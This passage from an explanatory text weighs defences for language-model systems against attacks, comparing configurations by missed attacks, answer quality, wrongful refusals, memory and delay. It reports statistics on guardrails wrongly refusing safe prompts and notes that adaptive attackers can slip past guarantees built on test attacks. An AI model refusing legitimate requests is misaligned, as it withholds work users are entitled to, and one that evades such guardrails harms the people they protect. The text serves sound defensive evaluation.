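| Low memory use | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion parameters | −0.02 s |

None of these combinations beats another on every measure. But when Luo and Han repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, the "security" combination allowed fewer successful attacks, gave better answers and wrongly refused fewer requests than the "answer quality" one. Only memory use and delay would still justify choosing the "answer quality" combination. A Pareto front therefore holds only for the model and attacks tested, and Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models.

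The result also depends on which measure of user harm is used to plot the front. On GPT-5.4-mini, the low-memory combination was the least harmful defence by wrongful refusals but the most harmful by answer quality. It wrongly refused 1.2% of safe but sensitive prompts, against 7.6% for the security combination, but it lowered the general quality of answers by 6.3%, while the security combination raised it by 1.4%.

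With a fixed limit, the owner first decides how much of one harm is acceptable and then minimises the other. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method that searches for instructions that let a guardrail pass as many harmless prompts as possible, with a statistical guarantee that the rate of missed attacks stays below a chosen value. Limiting missed attacks first suits a system in which one could be catastrophic. The guarantee depends on future attacks resembling the test attacks, but an adaptive attacker will try to use different ones.

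The shop has better reason to put the limit on harm to users. It can use its own records to count wrongly blocked sellers, but it can only guess how many attacks it faces and what $\lambda$ should be. It might rule out any defence that blocks more than 0.1% of legitimate sessions, then choose whichever remaining defence stops the most attacks under adaptive tests. To support a limit that low, it would need about 3,000 legitimate sessions without a false alarm.

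A defence can meet an overall target for blocked accounts while most of the harm falls on one group. If one seller in a thousand has a catalogue too large for a 50-upload limit, the shop could block all of those sellers and still meet a target of blocking at most 0.1% of accounts, although they might bring in much of its revenue. The shop should therefore set a separate target for large sellers, or give established accounts a higher upload allowance.
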